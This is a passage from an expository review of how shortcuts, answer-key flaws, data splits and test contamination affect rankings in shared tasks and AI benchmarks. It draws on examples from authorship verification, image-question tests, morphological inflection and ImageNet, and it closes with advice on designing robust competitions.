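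This verifier would have come second on the 2015 data, first on the 2014 essays and third on the 2014 novels. Bevendorff and colleagues tried four classifiers on the 2015 test data and ranked the best one, which inflates their result. But even the worst would have come fifth.

The verifier did poorly on other data, so they looked for the reason. Leaving out one of the seven numbers, a similarity score weighted by TF-IDF, lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, far more than leaving out any other. TF-IDF gives a character sequence more weight if it is frequent in a text and less if many texts in a collection contain it. The verifier had used the test set as the collection.

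This gave it a large advantage because the 2015 dataset consisted of hundreds of cases cut from only 15 plays by six authors. A character's name turns up in many passages from one play but in few or none from the others. TF-IDF gives such a name a high weight, so two passages that share it look very similar. They probably come from the same play and so have the same author. A system could therefore match passages by character names without learning anything about an author's style.

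Shared phrases and topic words helped in the same way, as did text that some of the 2014 fan fiction reused from the original books. The files also differed in quotation marks, dashes and line breaks, often because of the transcriber's habits.

To remove the advantage, Bevendorff and colleagues took the TF-IDF statistics from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. Accuracy on the 2015 data fell from 76.8% to 59.8%; guessing would score 50%. The verifier had also rescaled its seven numbers to fit their range in the test set. When the researchers kept the test-set statistics but dropped the rescaling, accuracy fell to 62.2%, so the high score required both kinds of information about the other cases.

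A forensic linguist normally has only the case at hand, so Bevendorff and colleagues proposed that organisers show a system one case at a time and prevent it from using earlier cases. PAN's TIRA platform could enforce this.

The researchers also assembled a new corpus of 274 cases from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. They cleaned up the formatting, took the two texts in each same-author case from different books, and used each author only once within a genre and period. A classifier that used only the TF-IDF similarity got 57% right on this corpus, compared with 74% on the 2015 data. The crude verifier still reached about 70% without that measure, so it had some ability to recognise style, although there were only 82 test cases. Its results show that an entrant could have ranked highly at PAN through shortcuts. The study doesn't show that the winners did so, and it gives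 no results for them on the new corpus.

### PAN from 2020 to 2022

PAN brought verification back in 2020 with a three-year plan of increasingly difficult tasks. Several of the organisers had co-written the 2019 critique. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set of about 276,000 pairs of fan-fiction texts, compared with 100 cases in 2015. The organisers standardised punctuation and spacing, limited how often any author or fictional universe appeared, and included two crude baselines in the ranking.

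The winner scored 0.935, far above the better baseline's 0.747, although three of the 13 entries scored below both baselines. Systems were still more likely to attribute two texts to one author if their topics were similar, and the different-author pairs they got wrong tended to be close in topic. In 2020 the test authors and fictional universes had also appeared in the training data, an example of the wider problem of overlap between training and test data. PAN tested on new authors and universes in 2021.

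Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* that BERT gave heavy weight to one topic cue, the names of characters. They replaced each name with a general label, such as "person" for "Wolverine", and retrained the model. Its score on Reddit posts about the darknet, which it had never seen in training, rose from 67.0 to 72.6. Hiding a shortcut during training can therefore improve a system as well as reveal what it had relied on.

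For 2022, PAN switched to essays, emails, business memos and text messages from 112 people, and each pair combined two of these types. A crude baseline using four-character sequences came first with 0.600, ahead of all seven entries (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*). The previous year's winner scored 0.310.

The baseline had hardly any skill either, so its result doesn't show that simple methods now worked best. It answered "same author" for 9,199 of the 10,478 pairs and "different authors" for just 17. The final score was the average of five metrics, including F1 for same-author pairs, which gives 0.667 to a system that always answers "same author" when half the pairs match. The baseline's F1 was 0.669, while the previous winner, which almost always answered "different authors", got 0.002. Another metric, AUROC, measures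 how well a system's confidence separates the two kinds of pairs, and guessing gives 0.5. On AUROC, the best entry got 0.598 and the baseline 0.546. All the systems were therefore close to chance, and their ranking depended heavily on which answer they favoured.

### Image questions without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) includes all three tests, applied to models that answer questions about images. The researchers gave four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the questions from six benchmarks but withheld the images and videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described details of images they had never received.

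Part of the accuracy a model keeps without images comes from lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that gets 80% with images and 50% by guessing keeps 62.5% of its accuracy without any shortcut. Prompt wording also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped on all three benchmarks they tried. A test can therefore understate how much a model can do without an input if the prompt says the input is missing.

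Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average.

Finally, they rebuilt three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after:

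| Benchmark | Questions kept | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Those two are now only one or two points apart, which is too close to rank them on about 500 questions. The clearer change is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

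The filter removed about three quarters of the questions, but not all of those were necessarily flawed. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so the filter would remove nearly half of a sound benchmark. It also leaves questions where the models' first guess from the text is wrong, which may explain why scores on MicroVQA fell to around or below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that took no part in the filtering.

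### What a high score on partial input proves

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model given the answer options but not the question or image reached 51% accuracy on a ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This result doesn't show how the model reached its answers on the full test because, as the paper points out, a system that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one.

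A model may also be able to work out the hidden part. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models, shown only the four answer choices of a medical question, reconstructed the question about 25% of the time. A model that infers the question and then answers it correctly has used medical knowledge, though this is not quite the skill the test was meant to measure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks for this by having the model guess the missing question as well as the answer. It then uses a second prompt to judge whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. If not, a correct answer is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

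A model's written reasoning can help show whether it used a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models given the full question often used the same strategies as when they saw only the choices. But written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, since the models in the image study wrote convincing descriptions of images that weren't there. Rebuilt items avoid this problem because they test whether models still perform well when the shortcut no longer works.

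### The limits of balancing

The mirrored argument items are an example of balancing, which means adding or removing items until a cue no longer favours any answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't remove every shortcut without also removing what a system should learn. Their example is a tiny training set for judging whether a phrase is positive:

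| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a system can still memorise the pairs of words. If it learns that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding "very good" with a negative label, and the data would then contain nothing to learn. Longer texts have the same problem with longer combinations of words.

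Some correlations are also worth learning. For example, knowing that people are usually happy to receive a gift helps a reader understand many sentences that don't say so. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing a dataset can remove some misleading cues, but they doubt that it can remove all of them while keeping the useful ones.

Another weakness of filtering out easy items is that the result depends on the model used to filter them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way, which left 8,128. With these questions also hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

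Some of this success may reflect legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the law, so someone who knows the Civil Code can reject the second without reading the question. Ovcharov also checked whether models had memorised the published exam and found no evidence that this explained their scores.

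A model can beat chance without reading the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the filtered questions and scored 29.2%, because A was the right answer 29% of the time. An organiser who runs this kind of test should therefore shuffle the options or calculate the score from always choosing the position each model chooses most often.

Ovcharov tried rewriting the wrong options too, but the score without the question then fell to 16.8%. A score that far below chance is also evidence of a shortcut, since a system can gain by avoiding the option that looks right. The format of the options made more difference. In LEXam, another set of law exams, the options are combinations such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, and models scored at chance without the question.

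Organisers can also withhold the options and ask for a written answer. *From Small to Large* did this with medical questions and compared smaller and larger models from each of six providers. The average gap between them grew from 10.1 points on multiple choice to 13.4 on written answers, and it grew for every provider. The study had to use a language model to grade the written answers, and that grader needs the same checks as any other model judge.

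## Re-splitting the data and collecting new test sets

Even when no single test item contains a shortcut, the training data may reveal part of the answer because of how the organiser split the data. Researchers check for this problem by re-splitting the data and by collecting new test sets.

One way to change the test data is to split the same dataset again to remove a particular kind of overlap between the training and test sets. This needs no new annotation, but it requires retraining every system. Another way is to collect new test data by the original procedure and run the already trained systems on it. This can reveal systems that do well only on the test set their developers tuned them on. But nobody can repeat the procedure exactly, so a drop in scores may come from differences in how the new data was collected.

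### Kind, Kinder and Kindern

In the 2020 SIGMORPHON task, systems inflected words in 90 languages. Given a word's dictionary form, or lemma, and a set of grammatical features, a system had to produce the matching form. For example, it should turn the German "Kind" (child) with the features "dative, plural" into "Kindern". Ten teams submitted 22 systems, according to *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*. For each language, the organisers randomly assigned 70% of the forms to the training set, 10% to the development set and 20% to the test set.

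The random split often put forms of the same lemma in both the training and test sets. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, explain why this makes the task easier. No clear rule determines which of several plural endings a German noun takes. A system that has seen the plural "Kinder" in training only has to add the regular dative "-n" to produce "Kindern", while one that has never seen a plural of "Kind" could just as plausibly guess "Kinden" or "Kinds".

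They therefore split the data by lemma, so that all the forms of a word went into the same part. The training sets shrank by only 3.5% on average, too little to explain a large drop. They trained and tested three of the four top-ranked systems on both splits, along with a simple neural network of their own:

| System | Official accuracy (%) | Rerun, original split (%) | Rerun, split by lemma (%) |
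|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin-02 | 90.9 | 90 | 76 |
| CULing | 91.2 | 88 | 63 |
| Transformer baseline | 90.1 | 90 | 53 |
| Goldman and colleagues' network | – | 85 | 39 |

DeepSpin-02 and the organisers' transformer baseline had tied for first in the rerun but were 23 points apart on the new split. DeepSpin-02 also came first in all nine language families that had at least three languages. On the original split, three different systems had each led in at least one family.

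Re-splitting the data changed the gaps between systems more than their order. CULing overtook the baseline in the reruns, but it already had the highest accuracy in the official results. Compared with those results, only CULing and DeepSpin-02 swapped places. The original split mainly made systems of very different ability look alike.

The drop was largest in languages with little training data, where some systems lost up to 95 points, compared with about 10 in languages with plenty of data. DeepSpin-02 held up best where data was scarce. Its developers had trained one model on all 90 languages for the official task, while CULing and the baseline used a separate model for each language, which may explain the difference.

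Goldman and colleagues couldn't retest the task's winning system, from the University of Illinois, because the team had not published a working implementation. The organisers had ranked the systems by how often each was statistically tied with the best one in a language. The new split shows that the other leading systems differed far more than this ranking suggested, but it doesn't show whether Illinois would still have come first.

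### Unseen words and unseen categories

The organisers of the next SIGMORPHON task also found a large drop on unseen lemmas, which Pimentel and Ryskina (2021), in *SIGMORPHON 2021 Shared Task on Morphological Reinflection*, report. A system can lack experience of a grammatical category too, such as the dative plural, if the training data contains no word in that category. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, controlled both kinds of overlap. If the training data contains only "eating" and "ran", there are four kinds of test item. The table gives the accuracy of the two leading systems, CLUZH and UBC, after training on the larger of two training sets:

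| What the training data contains | Example | CLUZH (%) | UBC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word and the category, but not together | Past tense of "eat" | 91.0 | 89.5 |
| Only the category | Past tense of "see" | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| Only the word | Infinitive of "run" | 41.4 | 50.6 |
| Neither | Third person singular of "go" | 60.3 | 66.2 |

When the category was familiar, a new word cost these systems only about 4 points. A new category cost far more. (Both systems did better on items where everything was new than on those where only the category was. The organisers couldn't explain this and suspected a side effect of their splitting method.)

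UBC won overall by 71.3% to 67.9%, but that result depends on the mix of items. If s is the share of test items with a familiar category, the two systems' scores are roughly

CLUZH = 89.75s + 47.87(1 − s)

UBC = 88.06s + 55.93(1 − s)

CLUZH wins when s is above about 83%. The formula is approximate because it combines averages over many languages with different mixes. The 2022 organisers aimed for an s of 50%, but an ordinary random split gives a much higher value. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023) found in *Morphological Inflection* that random sampling gave 96% in six languages with their larger training sets. At that share, CLUZH would win by 88.1% to 86.8%. The 2022 organisers likewise thought data from earlier years would probably have hidden UBC's advantage.

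The mix can also make one language look harder than another. In the 2018 task, with the smallest training sets, the best system scored 39.5% on Turkish and 65.0% on Azeri, although the two languages are closely related and inflect words in very similar ways. Categories that appeared in the training data accounted for 39.6% of the Turkish test items and 71.0% of the Azeri ones, so the gap probably came more from the sample than from the languages.

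Unfamiliar categories aren't always a fair test, because in some languages a form can't be predicted from its features. The 2022 organisers suggest asking whether an undergraduate could solve the item. They give an example from Turkish, where forms are often predictable: someone who has seen a few other forms of "guakamole" can work out that its dative plural is "guakamolelere". The systems still did poorly on unfamiliar categories in languages like Turkish.

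The two groups disagree about how much unseen words matter. Kodner and colleagues found in 2023 that an unseen category lowered accuracy by 48 to 50 points on average and an unseen lemma by less than 2. They said they had failed to replicate Goldman's result, which they described as a 95% drop. That figure was the largest drop for any system and language, but Goldman's average drop of 30 points is still far more than 2. Kodner and colleagues suggest that the splitting method, the choice of systems or unmeasured overlap in categories could explain the difference.

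The amount of training data probably matters too. In *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0*, Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues (2023) split all the data by lemma and supplied 10,000 training forms for each language. A transformer baseline with the same design as the one that scored 53% averaged 81.6%. The languages were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier finding that well-documented languages lost only about 10 points.

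A team from Illinois came first again in 2023, with 84.3%. Like the 2020 winner, its system could build a word from both ends. But much of its lead over the baseline came from Japanese, where the baseline scored only 26.3% because it had no way to handle characters it hadn't seen in training. Without Japanese, the Illinois system averages 83.9% and the baseline 83.7%. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about how the 2020 winner would have done on unseen words.

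Which split is more realistic depends on the use. Goldman and colleagues imagined a user who has complete tables of forms for some words and wants them for others. Kodner and colleagues point out that most words occur in only a few of their forms in ordinary text. In the Spanish that adults speak to children, the median verb appears in two of about three dozen possible forms, so a learner must handle both new words and new categories.

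### A second ImageNet test set

In image recognition, model rankings were much more stable when researchers collected new test data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether nearly a decade of tuning on the same images had produced models that did well only on those images. They gathered photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Online workers selected the ones that showed the right object, and the researchers removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The new test set had 10,000 images in 1,000 classes.

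Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The winner changed, but the top models were so close that the change means little. Each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the new first- and third-place models have the same score to one decimal place.

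Newer models lost slightly less than older ones on the new images. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had built on years of results from the same test set. On average, a model that scored one point higher than another on the old images scored 1.1 points higher on the new ones. In a parallel test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not affect the ranking.

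"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports results on newly collected test images, which the researchers concluded were slightly harder than the originals. To see how much the selection of images mattered, they built three test sets from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had selected each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set with the lowest selection rate (73%) and 2.1 points above it on the set with the highest (93%). That 14-point range equals the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

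Recht and colleagues tried to match the selection rates of the original images, but they estimated each rate from only about ten workers. Some mediocre images got a high rate by luck, and the unfiltered Flickr pool contained more mediocre images than the original test set did. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and several colleagues corrected for this and found that it explained all but about 3.6 points of the nearly 12-point drop.

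### Why the order can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how all the scores can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each system has a skill s, and it classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all the images gives

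accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set may have a different μ and σ, but these are the same for every system. The system with the higher s therefore has the higher expected accuracy on any such test set, and only chance can change the order.

The model also predicts that the old and new accuracies will lie on a straight line after one applies the inverse of Φ to both. A line through the published scores for PNASNet and AlexNet gives 66.7% for ResNet-152 and 62.0% for VGG-19 on the new images, and the measured values were 67.0% and 61.9%. Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, since other models would give a similar pattern.

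The systems keep their order in this model because it describes each system's skill with a single number. Describing the inflection systems requires at least two numbers, one for familiar categories and one for new ones. CLUZH was better on familiar categories and UBC was better on new ones, so changing the mix of items could change the winner.

Competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers post prediction problems, provide a cleaner test of the effect of tuning. During a competition, entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, and a public leaderboard ranks them by those scores. The final ranking uses another part, which usually comes from the same random division, so any systematic gap between the two scores points to tuning on the public part. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs, one of the researchers behind the new ImageNet test set, and several colleagues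 compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Rankings can still change at the end, because entrants' scores are often so close that a different sample of cases reorders them.

Later work by Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, suggests that rankings can survive much larger changes in the data. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a collection about as large as ImageNet but deliberately different, with other classes and with web images chosen by their captions without human checking. They trained well-known image-recognition designs from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. New data therefore doesn't have to resemble the old for a ranking to hold, if the systems can first learn from it and the task is still to sort labelled pictures into many classes.

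Researchers usually test language models without first training them on the task, and different tests often rank the models differently. In 2025 Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 language models the same extra training on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more across benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement had apparently come from how well each model's original training had prepared it for a particular kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Florian Dorner had earlier found that newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of computing on two popular tests, but that the advantage largely disappeared once all the models had been trained on the task.

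Ranking models after extra training measures what they can learn to do. Someone who plans to use a model as it is would still want the ordinary ranking, and outsiders can't do this training unless the model's developer allows it.

These studies suggest that a ranking tends to survive fresh data but may change when the test demands another skill. The inflection study is a particularly good test of this because Goldman and colleagues kept the same words, retrained every system, and changed only which words appeared in training. A tie became a 23-point gap on data from 90 languages, so retraining alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, and chance can't explain the change.

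There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy on the original images, and a ranking with such a wide spread will keep most of its order under almost any change. Second, the explanation would be empty if researchers decided that a test required a new skill only after seeing the order change. The 2022 inflection task avoids this second problem because its organisers defined the four kinds of item before they scored any system.

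### Test items in the training data

The most direct form of overlap occurs when the test items themselves are in the training data. Suppose a share c of the items has leaked to a system that would normally get a share a of them right but gets r right after seeing them in training. Its score then rises by

c × (r − a)

If 20% of the test items leak to a system and its accuracy on them rises from 70% to 95%, its overall score rises by 5 points. It will then overtake any rival that was less than 5 points ahead and had not seen the items. If all the systems benefit equally, their order stays the same, but their scores are too high.

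The organisers of a shared task can check their own training data for such items, although partial matches are easy to miss. Goldman and colleagues mention a dataset for splitting long sentences into shorter ones, in which other researchers found the same facts in the training and test parts. Overlap can also lower a score, because a system that has memorised a form from the training data gets no credit for it if the test answer is different. In SIGMORPHON 2020, 3.6% of test items had the same lemma and features as a training item but a different form as the answer. In Danish, 33% did.

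With language models, outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, so they write new questions instead. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The strongest models lost little. A model that lost 8 points would fall behind any model that had trailed it by less than 8 points and lost none, so the drops affected rankings most in the middle of the table.

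In a 2025 case, leaked test items changed a comparison between training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics, even when the rewards were random or wrong. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that these models could complete many of the test problems from their opening words, a sign that the problems had been in their training data. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in that data. On these, only correct rewards consistently improved the models.

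New test questions can enter the next model's training data once they are public. Related material in the training data can also help a model, as when GPT-5.2 solved flawed SWE-bench tasks whose hidden requirements appeared in later versions of the software. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test questions would miss such material.

### Random, standard and adversarial splits

Most language datasets come with a standard split, which lets researchers compare a new system with published scores without retraining the old ones. In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick argued that relying on the standard split also makes rankings depend on one arbitrary division of the data. They retrained nine programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, each of which had been reported as the best on the same standard split. They could not reliably reproduce some of the published rankings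 on random splits, and recommended comparing systems on several of them.

Two years later, Anders Søgaard and three colleagues replied that random splits are too easy as well. Sentences from the same source resemble each other, so scores on a random split overstate how well a system will do on newly collected text. They said a benchmark should ideally have several independently collected test sets. Failing that, they recommended deliberately difficult splits, known as adversarial splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

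The inflection results support parts of both arguments. Kodner and colleagues drew five splits for every setting in their 2023 study. With ordinary random sampling, a system's best and worst scores differed by about 4 points on average. When they limited the share of familiar categories to half, the difference grew to 12 or 13 points, because scores depended heavily on which categories the training data happened to include. With the larger training sets, the average scores of the two best systems were only 0.25 points apart. The gap between them may vary less than their scores, since all the systems used the same splits, but a single split is still a poor basis for choosing between them.

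However, repeating a random split wouldn't have revealed the problem with categories. With the larger training sets, almost every random split produces a test set of mostly familiar categories, so averaging over many splits only gives a more precise measure of performance on such test sets. Controlling the overlap between training and test data measures something different, but the researcher has to choose which overlap to remove. In inflection, removing familiar words favours DeepSpin-02, while removing familiar categories favours UBC. A researcher who tried several such splits and reported one could influence which system wins, just as they could by choosing among several metrics.

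The ImageNet and Kaggle results weaken one common objection to standard splits, that years of reuse make the ranking meaningless. They don't address Gorman and Bedrick's point about luck in the original split, or the objection that the split may be too easy.

Kodner and colleagues recommend using several splits and scoring each kind of overlap separately. The drawback is that each added split requires training every system again, and they accept that in a shared task with a deadline there may be time for only a few.

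## Designing a shared task so that its ranking holds up

Many of the weaknesses that re-examinations expose come from decisions the organiser made before any team submitted. Organisers can avoid many of them, but each precaution takes money or time, or means giving up something else of value.

### Stating the ability and the use

The organiser should first write down what the ranking is meant to measure and who will act on it. *BIAS*, a reporting guideline for imaging challenges (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), contrasts the aim of finding the most sensitive algorithm for detecting lesions with that of finding the fastest one that is accurate enough. The two aims need different metrics and may have different winners. In the 2018 survey by Maier-Hein and colleagues, organisers had stated such an aim for only 38% of tasks.

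The intended use also affects which test data is suitable. Suppose algorithm A detects 90% of tumours and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients, while B detects 70% and clears 90%. If half the test patients have a tumour, A wins on accuracy by 85% to 80%. In a clinic where one patient in ten has a tumour, B would win by 88% to 81%. Among 1,000 such patients, A misses 10 tumours and raises 180 false alarms, while B misses 30 and raises 90. A hospital that worries mainly about missed tumours should still choose A. The organiser has to decide how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm before choosing a metric, and should say how the test patients differ from the patients the algorithm is intended for.

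Writing this down takes little time, but a precise aim limits the organiser to a narrower claim, and "detecting tumours in screening scans from two hospitals" will attract less attention than "detecting tumours".

### Fixing the rules before submissions open

The organiser should then publish the metric, the exact scoring program, the aggregation rule and the treatment of missing results. Someone who settles any of these after seeing the scores can change the winner, even without meaning to.

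*Metrics reloaded*, published in 2024, is a framework for choosing metrics in medical imaging. More than 70 experts developed it, according to *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025). An organiser answers questions about the task, such as whether the exact boundary of a structure matters or only its centre, and whether some structures are very small. The answers form a "problem fingerprint", which determines the recommended metrics. The developers supply an online toolkit that guides the organiser through the questions, as well as standard scoring code.

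The framework's developers advise against relying on a single metric because a boundary measure, for instance, can miss a hole inside an object. However, different metrics may produce different winners, and combining the metrics requires choosing weights, which is also debatable. Three imaging competitions between 2018 and 2022 based their final rankings on two identical metrics, which is easy to do by accident because the Dice coefficient, for example, is also called the F1 score. One solution is to rank systems by a single metric and report the others beside it.

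To make organisers commit to their rules, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommended in the 2018 study that they publish a full description of each challenge before it starts. The study listed 53 items to include, from the type of scanner to the method of computing ranks. Organisers of earlier tasks had reported a median of 62% of these items. The MICCAI conference put 40 of the items into its 2018 application form and required organisers to complete at least 90% of them. The median among the 16 proposals was 100%, which mainly shows that organisers provide this information when it is required.

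*BIAS* expanded the list to 42 main items and 79 sub-items. In 2020 MICCAI began to register accepted designs in a public archive before the challenges ran, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. By June of that year, the organisers of 8 of the 28 challenges had changed their designs, mostly to adjust the schedule during the pandemic. Under MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* for 2026, the conference rejects incomplete design documents without review, and organisers must justify any later change to the metric or ranking and get it approved. MIDL, another imaging conference, also asks for a structured description in its *Call for challenges*.

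Publishing the metric early gives teams more time to tune their systems to it, as some translation teams did at WMT. An organiser with enough money can counter this by announcing that people will judge the leading systems. Fixed rules can also preserve a mistake. If the organiser finds one after submissions arrive, someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide on the change.

### Choosing the size of the test set

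The number of test items should depend on the smallest gap that the organiser wants to detect. If g is the true gap between two systems and d is the share of items that exactly one of them gets right, the number needed is about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². With it, the test has an 80% chance of finding the gap significant at the usual 5% threshold. In the earlier example of two systems that disagreed on 60 of 500 items, d is 0.12, which gives:

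| True gap (percentage points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 370 |
| 3 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 2,350 |
| 1 | 9,400 |

A test set of 500 items, the size of several well-known benchmarks, would reliably separate two systems only if their scores differed by at least about 4.3 points. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,350 items. Comparing all 190 pairs among 20 systems requires a stricter threshold, and if the organiser divides the 5% significance level by 190, detecting the same gap takes about 6,000 items. These figures depend on the share of items that only one of the two systems gets right, which the organiser can estimate by running two existing systems on a small pilot set.

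For scores such as Dice, the formula becomes n = 7.85 × s² / g², where s is the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores on the same scan. If s is 0.10, detecting a gap g of 0.03 takes about 87 scans. With 20 scans, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.06. Both formulas assume that the cases are independent.

The main difficulty with a larger test set is the time needed for annotation. If two people spend five minutes each on an item, 2,350 items take about 390 hours. MICCAI now reviews some proposals a year early because large-scale annotation is hard to fit between acceptance and the event. A larger test set also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. With a fixed budget, an organiser may do better to annotate fewer items, check them more carefully, and accept that only large score gaps between systems will be reliable.

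### Checking the key and trying to beat the test

Before launch, at least two people should check a random sample of the answer key, using the methods described for correcting a key. If they find no errors in 100 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a system one point behind the leader could overtake it only by repeating the key's mistakes about 32 percentage points more often, so the organiser could reasonably go ahead. If they find ten errors, the organiser would need to have the rest of the key checked, or at least the items on which pilot systems disagree.

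Every extra person who checks the test labels has seen the answers, so *BIAS* includes a statement of who had access to the labels and when.

The organiser should also enter deliberately bad systems. One could always give the same answer, another could give no answer, and a third could receive the input without an essential part, such as the claim in the argument test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Entering a system that gives no answer would have revealed this before launch.

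These crude entries take little effort because they need no new annotation, but a high score from one of them doesn't prove that the real competitors rely on the same shortcut. Finding the pattern behind the score and changing how the items are written is safer than deleting items until the crude entries fail, even if the rewriting delays the event. The crude entries should stay in the published ranking so that readers can see how far above them the winner is.

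### Keeping the test hidden

A hidden test set prevents teams from training on the answers, but outsiders can't check those answers for errors. When Jin and Zhu audited Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the questions whose reference queries were public. The organiser of a one-off event can release all the answers once the results are final. If a leaderboard stays open, its organiser can publish a random sample of items, stop scoring on them and keep the rest hidden, though each release uses up items that cost money to make.

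Many organisers now keep the test inputs hidden too, by running the teams' software themselves. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) covers 249 imaging challenges from 2018 to 2023. Until 2021, teams submitted only their results in more than 70% of tasks each year. By 2023, 75% of tasks required the algorithm or code. When the organiser runs the software, a team can't leave out the scans its system does badly on, and a later researcher may be able to run the same systems on new data. But the organiser has to pay for computing and may lose companies that won't hand over their software.

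### Publishing the result and keeping the evidence

The published table should show a range of possible ranks for each system, or group systems into tiers that the test can't separate. A free toolkit from Wiesenfarth and colleagues calculates rank intervals from the scores on each case, so this adds little work. Yet they found that 27% of 83 challenge papers in journals contained only tables of final ranks or figures of aggregate scores.

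Sponsors and participants may object that a tier of six has no winner. Reinke and colleagues found cash prizes in 39% of imaging tasks, with a median of €1,814 where the amount was known. An organiser can split the prize within the top tier or announce a tie-break in advance, such as lowest running cost. Maier-Hein and colleagues asked in 2018 whether challenges should name a winner at all, but acknowledged that competition is a large part of why researchers enter. Tiers don't make up for a small test set, because with too little data every system may land in the top tier.

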